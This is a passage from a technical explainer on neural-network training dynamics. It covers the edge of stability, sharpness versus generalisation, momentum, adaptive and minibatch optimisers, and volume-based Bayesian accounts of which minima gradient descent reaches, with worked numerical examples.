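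They use the training example x = (0.5, 3) with answer 1, and assume that the true function is x₁ + x₂ plus noise. Gradient descent from small, equal weights ends near the solution with the smallest norm if the step size is small. If the step size is too large for that solution to be stable, suppose that training ends at a solution with sharpness exactly 2/η. We can then calculate the following values, where the error is half the average squared difference from x₁ + x₂ on new inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution:

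| Step size η | w₁² | w₂² | Squared norm | Sharpness | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.167 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 12 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 10 | 0.45 |
| 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 1.05 | 7.7 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 1.40 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 5 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

The true function has w₁² = w₂² = 1. None of the solutions that fit the training example matches it, but the one at η = 0.26 is close to the best of them. With a smaller step size, the network relies too much on the second input, and with a larger one, it relies too much on the first.

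In practice, gradient descent diverges before it reaches the flattest solution, even though stable solutions still exist. Every run above the critical step size that converged had a lower error than the solution with the smallest norm. Matveev and colleagues suggest that similar divergence may hide the rising part of the curve in some real networks. They also give a simple classification problem in which the flattest solution can do much better than the one gradient flow favours. These examples show that neither low norm nor low sharpness is always best, but we can't use them to predict which step size will suit a real dataset.

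### Does low sharpness predict good performance?

According to an older idea, flat minima work better on new data because small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss there. If this were generally true, we could infer that a larger step size improves performance on new data, since it lowers the sharpness.

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested the idea on several hundred networks. They used adaptive sharpness rather than the largest Hessian eigenvalue. In its main form, adaptive sharpness measures how much the loss rises under the worst small change to the weights, with each weight's change limited in proportion to its size. Rescaling a ReLU unit leaves this quantity unchanged, so the rescaling objection doesn't apply.

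Among 56 Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%, the correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. A negative correlation means the flatter networks tended to do worse. Among 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, the correlation was never above 0.04, even on tests where their error rates varied widely.

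Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Networks trained with larger step sizes tended to have lower adaptive sharpness, especially when compared with networks trained with the same data augmentation. Among ResNets with the same augmentation, those with lower adaptive sharpness also tended to have lower test error, but this relationship did not hold across all the ResNets.

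CLIP is a model pretrained on a large collection of images and captions. Among 71 versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet, larger step sizes again produced flatter networks, but these made more errors on drawings, sketches and other unusual pictures. Large steps probably overwrite features from pretraining that would have helped with such pictures.

These results undermine the argument that a larger step size must help generalisation because it leads to flatter minima. They don't show that the edge of stability is useless for generalisation, since the networks were trained with minibatches and adaptive sharpness is not the quantity that gradient descent holds at 2/η. Andriushchenko and colleagues also show, in a diagonal linear network, that the best measure of flatness depends on the data. An average over directions suits tasks where only a few inputs matter, while a worst-case measure suits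 tasks where all of them matter about equally.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found a different kind of counterexample. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits also fits any 600 of them. When the loss is computed on those 600 alone, this network is at a sharper minimum than one trained only on them, yet it classifies new digits far better. "Sharp" here means that the surrounding region of low loss has a small volume, not that the largest eigenvalue is high. According to Fan and colleagues, most sharp minima generalise poorly, and training on the small dataset almost never finds the ones that generalise well.

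The evidence that a larger step size generally improves the learned function is weak. There is better evidence that in small image tasks with full-batch training, some step size above the critical value often gives a lower test error than gradient flow does. Lower sharpness alone doesn't explain this improvement.

### When the weights never settle

All these comparisons measure sharpness at a single set of weights. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* that this is the wrong measurement if the weights never settle. With a constant step size and random minibatches, the weights can keep moving around a bounded region indefinitely. Even without randomness, two runs at the edge of stability that start very close together may drift apart.

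A random attractor is the whole set of weight values that training keeps visiting. For a fixed sequence of minibatches that stretches back indefinitely, it is the set that training would have approached by now from any bounded region of starting points in the distant past. It can have a fractal shape, with a dimension much smaller than the number of weights.

One step of gradient descent multiplies a small gap between two nearby points in weight space by 1 − ηλ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. At the edge of stability, gaps grow along at least one direction and shrink along others. Tuci and colleagues base their "sharpness dimension" on the older Lyapunov dimension, which compares the growth with the shrinkage.

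Suppose η = 0.01 and the Hessian of a three-weight model has the eigenvalues 210, 50 and 10 at every step. Ignoring signs, the multipliers are 1.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A short line along the first direction grows by 10% per step. A small patch that spans the first and third directions shrinks by 1%, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The dimension therefore lies between 1 and 2, and the Lyapunov formula gives

1 + ln(1.1)/|ln(0.9)| ≈ 1.90.

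If the smallest eigenvalue were 60 instead of 10, its multiplier would be 0.4, the next-largest multiplier would be 0.5, and the dimension would fall to about 1.14. The sharpness is 210 in both cases, so the largest eigenvalue alone can't determine the dimension. The new measure applies the same idea to real training, where the multipliers change from place to place. It takes the largest values on the attractor and averages over the minibatch noise.

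Tuci and colleagues prove that the gap between training error and error on new data has an upper limit that depends on this dimension instead of the number of weights. The limit holds for the worst point on the attractor, and they report that experiments with fully connected networks and with GPT-2, a small language model, support the theory. This result is a good reason to distrust a single sharpness reading taken while the weights are still moving. It matters less for full-batch runs that converge to a stable minimum, since the weights then stay at one point.

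The result also doesn't imply that larger steps are better, because it only limits the gap between the two errors, and both can be large even when the gap is small. Changing η could raise or lower the dimension, because it changes every multiplier 1 − ηλ and also leads training to places with different eigenvalues λ.

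## Minibatch training and other optimisers

Most of the results so far concern plain gradient descent on the full training set. In practice, people usually train on small random batches, and most optimisers use momentum or rescale the gradient. These changes move the stability threshold, and some also change which measure of curvature it applies to.

### Momentum

Momentum carries part of each step over into the next. Polyak's version keeps a decaying sum v of past gradients:

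v(t+1) = βv(t) + ∇L(w(t)),

w(t+1) = w(t) − ηv(t+1).

In this section, β is the momentum coefficient, a number between 0 and 1 that practitioners often set to 0.9. On a quadratic with curvature a and its minimum at zero, the update becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) + β(x(t) − x(t−1)) − ηa·x(t).

At the threshold, the weight jumps back and forth between x and −x. Momentum alone would carry it from x to (1 + 2β)x, so the gradient step, ηax, must equal (2 + 2β)x to bring it to −x instead. The threshold for a is therefore (2 + 2β)/η, which is 380 at η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, compared with 200 without momentum.

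Nesterov momentum takes the gradient at the point where momentum alone would carry the weights. Here that point is (1 + 2β)x. The gradient there is 1 + 2β times as large, so the threshold falls by the same factor, to (2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β)), or about 136 with the same settings. Nesterov momentum therefore sets a lower limit on sharpness than plain gradient descent does, whereas Polyak momentum sets a higher one.

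*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) credits Cohen and colleagues with showing that sharpness rises to both thresholds in full-batch training and stays near them. Andreyev and colleagues found the same plateaus when training with large minibatches.

### Adaptive optimisers

Adam, AdaGrad and RMSprop divide each weight's gradient by a number that depends on the size of its past gradients. If we put these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix P, called the preconditioner, and leave out momentum, the update is

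w(t+1) = w(t) − ηP⁻¹∇L(w(t)).

While P stays fixed, we can change variables to z = P^(1/2)w. The update is then plain gradient descent on a loss with Hessian P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2). The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the preconditioned sharpness, and its threshold is 2/η.

For example, suppose the curvature is 1,000 along one weight and 10 along another, and P has entries 10 and 0.1. The preconditioned curvature is then 100 in both directions. At η = 0.01 the threshold is 200, so the preconditioned method is stable even though plain gradient descent would diverge.

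According to *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026), Cohen and several co-authors reported in 2022 that preconditioned sharpness settles at the threshold for adaptive methods. This limits ordinary sharpness only indirectly, because the preconditioner P changes during training. Doubling every entry of P would halve the preconditioned sharpness without moving the weights.

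### Other ways to measure a step

Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of a given length. Other optimisers follow the same principle but define length differently. In ℓ∞-descent, the length of a step is the largest change to any single weight, so every weight moves by the same amount. In spectral gradient descent, which underlies the optimiser Muon, the length is the largest factor by which the change to a layer's weight matrix can stretch an input.

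Islamov and colleagues define a generalised sharpness for any such measure of length ‖·‖:

S = max dᵀHd / ‖d‖², over all directions d.

Suppose there are two weights, each with curvature 60. The ordinary sharpness is 60, but under ℓ∞-descent the direction (1, 1) has length 1, so the generalised sharpness is 120. At η = 0.02 the threshold is 100, so plain gradient descent converges, but ℓ∞-descent multiplies an error along (1, 1) by −1.4 at every step.

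In full-batch experiments on image networks and a small Transformer, the generalised sharpness rose to 2/η and then stayed there or slightly above. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, the ordinary sharpness (the largest Hessian eigenvalue) remained well below 2/η under both ℓ∞-descent and spectral gradient descent, so measuring it alone would have led to the conclusion that these runs never reached the edge of stability.

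The measurements are less certain than those for plain gradient descent. For some definitions of length, finding the maximum is computationally intractable, so Islamov and colleagues estimated it by searching from several random starts, which can underestimate it. The theory is also weaker. On a quadratic with positive curvature in every direction, they prove convergence below the threshold from any starting point, but they prove divergence above it only for particular starting points, whereas plain gradient descent above its threshold diverges from almost every starting point.

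In some optimisers, the size of the update does not depend on the size of the gradient. SignGD, for instance, moves every weight by exactly η. Its threshold is 2/η multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so the threshold falls as the gradient shrinks, even when η is fixed.

### Optimisers that miss the threshold

Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, found larger departures from the theory in another set of full-batch experiments. They trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 13 optimisers, using five step sizes for each. They divided the measured sharpness by the theoretical threshold, adjusted for momentum and preconditioning, so a value of 1 would match the theory exactly.

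The median ratio was 0.95 for Polyak momentum and 0.96 for Adam. For plain gradient descent, the ratio rose from 0.90 at the smallest step size to 1.62 at the largest, a much bigger excess than Cohen and colleagues saw with squared error. For AdaGrad, it was 1.42 at η = 0.01 and 21.07 at η = 0.1. These ratios imply that AdaGrad's preconditioned sharpness rose from about 284 at the smaller step size to 421 at the larger one, even though the threshold fell tenfold.

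Lee and Lee point out that the threshold is exact for a fixed quadratic, but that a real optimiser need not keep moving along the sharpest direction. They therefore propose a ratio based on the step actually taken, which is the amount by which curvature reduces the expected fall in loss, divided by that expected fall. The median ratio stayed below or close to 1 for all the optimisers.

However, this agreement is partly guaranteed. The loss falls exactly when the new ratio is below 1, so the ratio must fluctuate around 1 in any run whose loss keeps going up and down. Litman's identity has the same limitation. We cannot use either to predict how sharp a solution AdaGrad will reach.

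### Why small batches lead to lower sharpness

Cohen and colleagues claim a precise threshold only for full-batch training. With minibatches, sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, and it levels off lower when the batches are smaller.

Part of the reason is that each minibatch has its own loss, with its own curvature. For example, a model might have one weight and two equally common minibatches, whose losses have the same minimum but curvatures of 10 and 190. The full-batch curvature is 100, well below the threshold of 160 at η = 0.0125, so full-batch gradient descent converges easily. SGD multiplies the error by 0.875 on the first minibatch and by −1.375 on the second. One step on each makes the error about 20% larger, so SGD diverges.

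More generally, let a be the average curvature and V its variance between minibatches. The average squared error shrinks only if

a + V/a < 2/η.

In the example, the left-hand side is 100 + 8,100/100 = 181. Smaller batches vary more, so V is larger and the average curvature has to be lower.

### Batch sharpness

In a network with many weights, the minibatches also differ in the direction of their gradients. Let g be the gradient of the loss on minibatch B, and H_B the Hessian of that loss. An SGD step changes the minibatch's own loss by approximately

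−η‖g‖² + ½η²·gᵀH_B g,

which is negative if gᵀH_B g/‖g‖² is below 2/η. Batch sharpness is the average of this ratio over random minibatches:

batch sharpness = E_B[gᵀH_B g / ‖g‖²].

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, introduced the quantity with a slightly different formula. They divide the average of gᵀH_B g by the average of ‖g‖², so minibatches with large gradients count for more. In the one-weight example, this ratio of averages is about 190, which exceeds the threshold of 160, while the average of the ratios is only 100. Later papers use the average of the ratios and describe the same plateau, which suggests that the two values are closer in real networks.

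An earlier measure, from Lee and Jang's *A new characterization of the edge of stability*, also accounts for the distribution of minibatch gradients. But it uses the curvature of the full-batch loss along those gradients, so it leaves out differences in curvature between minibatches.

Andreyev and Beneventano trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNets, mostly on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. Across a range of step sizes and batch sizes, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there. Ordinary sharpness stopped rising at about the same time, but at a lower level that depended on the batch size.

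A plateau alone doesn't show that training has reached a limit on stability. SGD keeps fluctuating even on a quadratic where it is stable, because each minibatch pulls the weights in a slightly different direction. Beneventano (2026), in *Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple*, describes how to distinguish the two cases by restarting training from saved weights with a slightly larger step size or a slightly smaller batch. If training was at the edge of stability, the loss spikes and the weights move to a different region. Otherwise, the fluctuations only get a little bigger.

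Andreyev and Beneventano made both changes in their experiments. Once batch sharpness had reached 2/η, either change made the loss spike, after which batch sharpness settled at the threshold again. Before that point, neither change caused a spike. Ordinary sharpness can't explain these results, because it was below 2/η before and after each change, and switching to a smaller batch does not alter the full-batch loss.

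This is good evidence that batch sharpness is closer than ordinary sharpness to the quantity that limits SGD. The evidence comes from image classifiers trained with squared error and fixed step sizes, so we don't know whether the same plateau appears in language models.

### A formula for the gap

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) extends self-stabilization to minibatches. In the noiseless feedback equations, x is the displacement along the sharpest direction and y is the sharpness minus 2/η. Gradient noise, with variance N along the sharpest direction, adds a random push to x at every step.

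As before, the sharpness can hold steady only if x² averages 2α/‖∇S‖², where α is the rate of progressive sharpening. Without noise, the oscillation keeps this size when y = 0. With noise, it would grow, because each step adds η²N to the average of x². To compensate, y has to be negative, so that each step also shrinks the existing oscillation. Treating x² and y as uncorrelated and setting the growth and the shrinkage equal gives

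gap = η‖∇S‖²N / (4α),

where the gap is the distance of the average sharpness below 2/η. With the numbers from the earlier example (η = 0.01, α = 100 and ‖∇S‖² = 10,000), the gap is N/4. A noise variance of 40 would lower the sharpness from 200 to 190. Since the variance of an average of b examples is proportional to 1/b, the formula predicts that the gap is too. Halving the batch size would double it.

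The main test trained a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01. The sharpness settled at 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. When the gap from the full-batch sharpness is plotted against batch size on logarithmic axes, the predicted slope is −1, but the fitted slope was −1.27. Reducing the batch size from 1,000 to 50 increased the gap about 40 times, instead of the predicted 20. In a convolutional network, the sharpness was about 202 with the full batch and 131 with batches of 50.

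These tests support the direction of the effect and, roughly, its scaling. They are weaker evidence for its absolute size, because the prediction is sensitive to how one measures α. They also used squared error. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually falls late in training even without minibatch noise, so the steady balance on which the formula depends can fail to hold.

Andreyev and Beneventano, by contrast, found no power law relating the gap to batch size. They measured the gap from 2/η, whereas the 2026 test measured it from the full-batch plateau of 207.8, which may explain part of the disagreement. If the 2026 gaps were measured from 2/η, which was 200 in that test, they would be 9.2 for batches of 50 and negative for batches of 1,000, so they could not follow a power law.

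The two papers also differ about the cause. Andreyev and Beneventano added random noise to full-batch gradients, much as in models that treat minibatch noise as a temperature. Neither noise of equal strength in every direction nor noise that matched each weight's minibatch variance held the sharpness well below 2/η. Only noise that reweighted the training examples, and so varied the curvature as well as the gradient, reproduced the effect. The gap formula contains only gradient noise along the sharpest direction. It would predict little effect from noise spread evenly over a huge number of directions, so the result for equal-strength noise alone doesn't refute it. But the formula leaves out the variation in curvature that made SGD diverge in the one-weight example, and gradient noise and curvature variation may both contribute.

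### Momentum with small batches

Small batches reverse the effect of Polyak momentum. Andreyev and colleagues found that batch sharpness then settles near 2(1 − β)/η instead of 2(1 + β)/η. At η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, that is 20 instead of 380.

Over many steps, each gradient moves the weights by η(1 + β + β² + …), or η/(1 − β) in total. When minibatch noise dominates, momentum therefore acts like a larger step size. For one weight, the largest stable step size satisfies

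1/η = a/(2(1 + β)) + V/(2a(1 − β)).

With a = 100 and no variation between minibatches, a momentum of 0.9 raises the largest stable step size from 0.02 to 0.038. With minibatch curvatures of 10 and 190, the same momentum lowers that step size from about 0.011 to 0.0023.

On 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, the lower plateau appeared with batches of up to about 16. Larger batches gave levels between the values given by the two formulas, and Andreyev and colleagues say much practical CIFAR-10 training falls in this range. Nesterov momentum had the same lower plateau but reached its full-batch level at smaller batch sizes.

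As a check, they raised the momentum coefficient β from 0.9 to 0.95 midway through a run with batches of 16. The loss spiked and batch sharpness settled at a lower level, as the small-batch formula predicts. They have no proof that batch sharpness determines stability with momentum, and the largest network they tested was a ResNet18.

### Is the limit still set by the step size?

For plain full-batch gradient descent, "set by the step size" is a fair description of the limit on sharpness, apart from the excess that Lee and Lee found at large step sizes. For other methods, the same step size can correspond to very different limits:

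| Method | Measure of curvature | Limit at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Sharpness | 200 |
| Polyak momentum (β = 0.9), full batch | Sharpness | 380 |
| Nesterov momentum (β = 0.9), full batch | Sharpness | 136 |
| RMSprop, full batch | Preconditioned sharpness | 200 |
| Spectral gradient descent, full batch | Generalised sharpness | 200 |
| SGD | Batch sharpness | 200 |
| SGD with momentum (β = 0.9), small batches | Batch sharpness | 20 |

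Doubling the step size η halves every limit in the table if everything else stays the same, but the limit also depends on the batch size, momentum and preconditioner. The rows use different measures of curvature, so a limit of 200 does not mean the same thing in each. AdaGrad's results also show that an optimiser can end up far above its theoretical limit.

Knowing all of these settings is not enough to predict the final sharpness. When Andreyev and Beneventano reduced the step size partway through training, batch sharpness returned to its new threshold, but the ordinary sharpness ended lower than in a run that had used the smaller step size throughout.

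Two training runs can settle at about the same sharpness and still reach different solutions. Andreyev and colleagues compared SGD at η = 0.01 with SGD at η = 0.001 and a momentum of 0.9, using batches of four. Both have an effective step size of 0.01, and their sharpness settled at about the same level, but the runs followed different paths, and the networks differed in both their weights and the functions they computed.

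## Why the step size does not appear in volume calculations

Without minibatch noise, the step size η does not appear in any of the standard volume formulas, because they give the sizes of regions of weight space and do not depend on the steps an optimiser takes. In minibatch training, η also scales the random noise in each update. This scaling is the basis of some volume-based explanations of why η matters.

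### The probability of a function

Let p(w) be the probability density of the initial weights. Mingard and colleagues define the prior probability of a function f as the chance that a random draw of the weights computes it:

P(f) = ∫ 1[w computes f] p(w) dw,

where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Prior-weighted sampling keeps only the draws that fit the training data D. The probability of f among them is

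P(f | D) = P(f)/P(D) if f fits the data, and 0 otherwise,

where P(D) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Suppose that six draws in a million compute f, two in a million compute g, and no other function fits. Then f has a probability of 75% and g has 25%. To calculate this we need the architecture, the data and the distribution of initial weights. There is no gradient step anywhere in the calculation, so η can't affect the answer.

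Mingard and colleagues compare this with the chance that an optimiser reaches f. With full-batch gradient descent, that chance is the share of starting points that lead to f, which is the size of f's basin of attraction. This share is also a volume, but it depends on η. To calculate it, we have to work out where training goes from each starting point, which is what the volume was supposed to predict.

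### The volume around one minimum

The second calculation measures the region of low loss around a minimum. Near a minimum with Hessian H, moving the weights by d raises the loss by about ½dᵀHd. The points where the loss has risen by less than ε form an ellipsoid, which extends √(2ε/λᵢ) from the centre along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ. With p weights, its volume is

V(ε) = V_p·(2ε)^(p/2) / √det(H),

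where V_p is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in p dimensions and det(H) is the product of all the eigenvalues. When we compare two minima of the same network, everything except the determinant cancels.

In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) use this approximation to estimate the Bayesian evidence for a model, which measures how well the model predicts the training data on average over its prior. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1/κ on each weight, one factor in the evidence is the product of √(κ/λᵢ) over all eigenvalues λᵢ. This product, called the Occam factor, is roughly the fraction of the prior's weight space that fits the data.

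They tested the idea on logistic regression with 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones. As they varied the strength of the weight penalty, the evidence, computed from the training set alone, closely followed the error on new images. When they randomised the labels, it always favoured a model that guesses at random. So a volume calculation can contain useful information about generalisation, even though it leaves out η.

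The determinant is impractical to compute for a large network, but researchers can estimate the volume directly. Fan and colleagues pick random directions and measure how far one can move along each before the loss exceeds a limit. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures this kind of low-loss region under a Gaussian or uniform distribution, so its volume is a probability. The inputs are again the loss, the weights and a fixed distribution.

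### Minima with flat directions

The ellipsoid formula fails if an eigenvalue is zero, because the determinant is then zero too. This is the usual situation in neural networks, where whole surfaces of weights fit the data equally well. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the formula with

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^q·(log(1/ε))^(m−1)

for small ε. The exponent q is called the learning coefficient, m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. If no eigenvalue is zero, q is p/2 and m is 1, which agrees with the ellipsoid. A smaller q means that more volume remains as ε shrinks.

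For example, the loss ½(xy)² is zero along both axes. Inside the square where x and y are between −1 and 1, the area with loss below ε is 4δ(1 + ln(1/δ)), where δ = √(2ε). Here q is ½ and m is 2, and the logarithm comes from the point where the axes cross. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) summarises the general result that the Bayesian posterior concentrates around the most singular solutions. In this example, the most singular solution is the crossing point, where the Hessian is zero, so it is also a stable minimum at any step size.

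But the learning coefficient does not always agree with stability. The loss ½ax² has q = ½ for every positive a, since the curvature changes only the constant c. Compare two minima in a model with two weights:

- At the first, the curvature is 100 in one direction, and the loss stays exactly flat for a distance of 1 in the other.
- At the second, the curvature is 1 in both directions.

The area with loss below ε is about 0.2√(2ε) around the first minimum and 2πε around the second. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the first area is about 45 times as large as the second, and this ratio grows as ε shrinks. Yet at step size η = 0.05, where the stability threshold 2/η is 40, gradient descent can settle at the second minimum but not at the first.

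### Two minima that the accounts rank differently

The conflict doesn't depend on flat directions. Consider two made-up minima, A and B, in a model with three weights. They have the same loss and the same prior density, but different Hessians:

| | Minimum A | Minimum B |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian eigenvalues | 100, 1, 1 | 40, 40, 40 |
| Determinant | 100 | 64,000 |
| Volume where the loss rises by less than 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.017 |
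| Multiplier along a sharpest direction at η = 0.04 | −3 | −0.6 |
| Multiplier along a sharpest direction at η = 0.01 | 0 | 0.6 |

A has √640 times the volume of B, so a volume argument favours A by about 25 to 1. At η = 0.04, the stability threshold is 50. Each step then triples any displacement from A along its sharpest direction, so gradient descent can settle only at B. At η = 0.01, the threshold is 200 and gradient descent can settle at either. The volume ratio is about 25 to 1 at both step sizes because it does not depend on η.

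At η = 0.04, the set of starting points that lead to A has zero volume. A minimum can therefore have a large low-loss region around it but a basin of attraction with zero volume.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Stability depends on the largest eigenvalue, whereas volume depends on the product of all of them. In a model with 1,000 weights, all with curvature 40, raising a single eigenvalue to 60 reduces the volume by only 18% but makes the minimum unstable at η = 0.04. Halving every eigenvalue instead multiplies the volume by about 10¹⁵⁰, but the minimum was already stable at that step size and remains so.

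The volume also changes smoothly with the curvature, while stability has a cutoff. If the largest eigenvalue rises from 49 to 51, the volume falls by only about 2%. But at η = 0.04, gradient descent can settle at a minimum where that eigenvalue is 49 and not at one where it is 51.

The choice of units also affects the stability of gradient descent, but not the Bayesian evidence. Suppose we measure a weight in units ten times as large, so that its value becomes ten times smaller. The curvature along it becomes 100 times greater, and the prior becomes ten times narrower. These changes cancel in the evidence, which, as Smith and Le point out, does not depend on how we parametrise the model. In gradient descent with η = 0.04, however, a direction with curvature 1 is stable, and the change of units makes it unstable by raising its curvature to 100.

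Finally, a volume calculation assigns each solution a probability, whereas full-batch gradient descent follows one path from each starting point. At η = 0.01, both A and B are stable, and which one training reaches depends on the starting point and the shape of the loss along that path.

### The area along the curve xy = 1

In the model with loss ½(1 − xy)², we can calculate the volume along the whole set of solutions. We again consider only positive weights. The low-loss region is a thin band around the curve xy = 1, where the error 1 − xy is between −δ and δ for some small δ. At a given x, the band extends from y = (1 − δ)/x to y = (1 + δ)/x, so its height is 2δ/x. Between x₁ and x₂, its area is

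∫ (2δ/x) dx = 2δ·ln(x₂/x₁).

The band's area is uniform in log x. The stretch from x = 1 to x = 2 has the same area as the stretch from x = 4 to x = 8, although the sharpness is 2 at x = 1 and about 64 at x = 8. The band is narrower where the sharpness S is higher, because its width is 2δ/√S. But the curve's length per unit of log x is √S, so the two effects cancel.

Area alone therefore doesn't favour flat minima in this model. The total area is also infinite, a problem that Fan and colleagues raise for neural networks in general, so we need a prior to get probabilities. With a standard Gaussian prior on both weights, the density is proportional to e^(−(x² + y²)/2). On the curve, x² + y² equals the sharpness, so flatter minima are closer to the origin, which is the only reason the prior favours them.

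We can now calculate how much of the probability lies on minima where gradient descent cannot settle. If u = 2 log x, the sharpness is 2cosh(u), and the probability density along the curve is proportional to e^(−cosh(u)). We calculated the percentages below by integrating this density numerically, and did not take them from published work.

| Step size η | Stability threshold | Prior-weighted share above the threshold |
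|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 44% |
| 1 | 2 | 100% |

At η = 0.5, about 13% of the prior-weighted samples sit at minima that are too sharp for gradient descent, and at η = 0.2 almost none do. A comparison at a small step size could therefore easily make the volume calculation look like a good approximation of training.

Even gradient flow does not reproduce these shares. Because it conserves x² − y², we can calculate that about 8.5% of Gaussian starting points lead to a sharpness above 4, compared with 13% under prior-weighted sampling. The figures differ because prior-weighted sampling measures the probability near the final weights, while gradient flow moves the weights some distance from each starting point before it stops. With gradient descent at η = 0.5, this share falls to zero.

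These are all differences between weights, since every minimum on the curve computes the same function. A prior-weighted calculation that counts only functions would give that function a probability of 100%, which is correct for every run that converges. In this model, the volume argument therefore predicts the final function but not the final weights.

### Step size as a temperature

People who favour a probabilistic account of training can reply that training in practice is noisy, and that the step size affects the noise. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) developed this idea in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, where they calculated the long-run distribution of the weights as SGD with a constant step size fluctuates around a minimum.

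In one dimension, let a be the curvature, b the batch size and C the variance of the gradient between individual examples. If η is small, the weight settles into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum, with variance

ηC/(2ab).

Its density is proportional to e^(−L/T), where L is the loss above the minimum and

T = ηC/(2b).

This distribution has the same form as that of a physical system at temperature T. Doubling the step size or halving the batch size doubles the temperature and makes higher losses more likely. *Learning Capacity* (2023) also describes the ratio of step size to batch size as a temperature. With a suitable η, the distribution can approximate a Bayesian posterior. Other values of η give a tempered posterior, in which the data count for more or less than usual.

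Smith and Le tested a consequence of this view. They define a noise scale

g = η(n/b − 1),

where n is the number of training examples. If performance depends on the noise scale, then the best batch size should grow in proportion to the step size. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 800 units on 1,000 handwritten digits. The best batch size was indeed proportional to η over a hundredfold range. At step sizes above about 3, accuracy fell whatever the batch size.

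Temperature can change which minimum is more probable, because it sets the balance between low loss and large volume. Suppose the loss at A is 0.01 higher than at B. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, A is 25·e^(−0.01/T) times as probable as B. At T = 0.01, A is favoured by about 9 to 1, while at T = 0.001, B is favoured by about 880 to 1. In this version of the volume argument, η therefore does affect the solution, through the temperature.

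But in this example, the temperature and the stability threshold have opposite effects as η grows. A larger η raises the temperature, which shifts probability towards A because A has the greater volume. It also lowers the stability threshold, which eventually rules A out. If the two minima have equal loss, the temperature cancels from the probability ratio, which is 25 to 1 in favour of A at any η.

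Minibatch noise is usually stronger along sharp directions, so sharp minima are less favored than this calculation suggests, but this need not reverse the ranking. If the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, the average rise in loss is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues. This sum is 102 at A and 120 at B, so the noise raises the loss slightly less at A.

### Removing the noise

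Full-batch gradient descent separates the step size's effect on temperature from its effect on stability. When the batch size b equals the number of training examples n, Smith and Le's noise scale is zero. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the covariance of the gradient noise as roughly (n − b)/(nb) times the covariance between examples, so the noise covariance is also zero when b = n. The temperature is then zero at every step size η, but the stability threshold is still 2/η.

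The threshold is missing from the temperature formula because of an approximation. Mandt and colleagues assume that the steps are small enough to replace SGD with a continuous-time equation. They also assume that the noise is Gaussian, that its covariance is roughly constant near the minimum, and that the loss there is quadratic. If we keep the last three assumptions but leave the steps discrete, each update multiplies the error by 1 − ηa and adds noise of variance η²C/b. Setting the variance before and after a step equal gives

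ηC / (ab(2 − ηa)).

This is the continuous-time variance multiplied by 2/(2 − ηa). The true variance is about 5% larger than the continuous-time approximation when ηa is 0.1, twice as large when ηa is 1, and 20 times as large when ηa is 1.9. At the stability threshold, ηa = 2, the true variance becomes infinite, but the continuous-time formula remains finite there and at every larger curvature.

If C is zero, the variance is zero for every curvature below 2/η. Above 2/η there is no long-run distribution, because any initial error grows. The 2/η limit therefore doesn't come from the noise. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about the stochastic differential equations that model SGD. With a full batch, these equations become gradient flow, which approximates gradient descent poorly at the edge of stability.

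A minibatch experiment could compare η = 0.01 and batches of 50 with η = 0.04 and batches of 200. If the training set is much larger than either batch, the two settings have nearly the same temperature, so an account based on temperature alone would predict the same distribution of solutions for both. But their full-batch stability thresholds (2/η) are 200 and 50. These would not be exact predictions for the final sharpness, because the actual stability limits also depend on how much the curvature varies between minibatches.

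Under self-stabilization, the oscillation at the edge of stability grows or shrinks until it keeps the sharpness near 2/η, so no fixed temperature sets its size. Someone who defends the temperature account by treating this oscillation as a kind of noise would still have to start from the stability threshold.

### A posterior with limited access

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, propose a more detailed link between SGD and the Bayesian posterior. They note that earlier work assumed non-degenerate minima, which neural networks generally don't have. They model the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material whose pores are regions of low loss. Narrow connections between the pores can keep training from reaching parts of the available volume.

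If the diffusion is roughly uniform within a region and a steady state exists, the density of the weights there is proportional to

e^(−γL/D),

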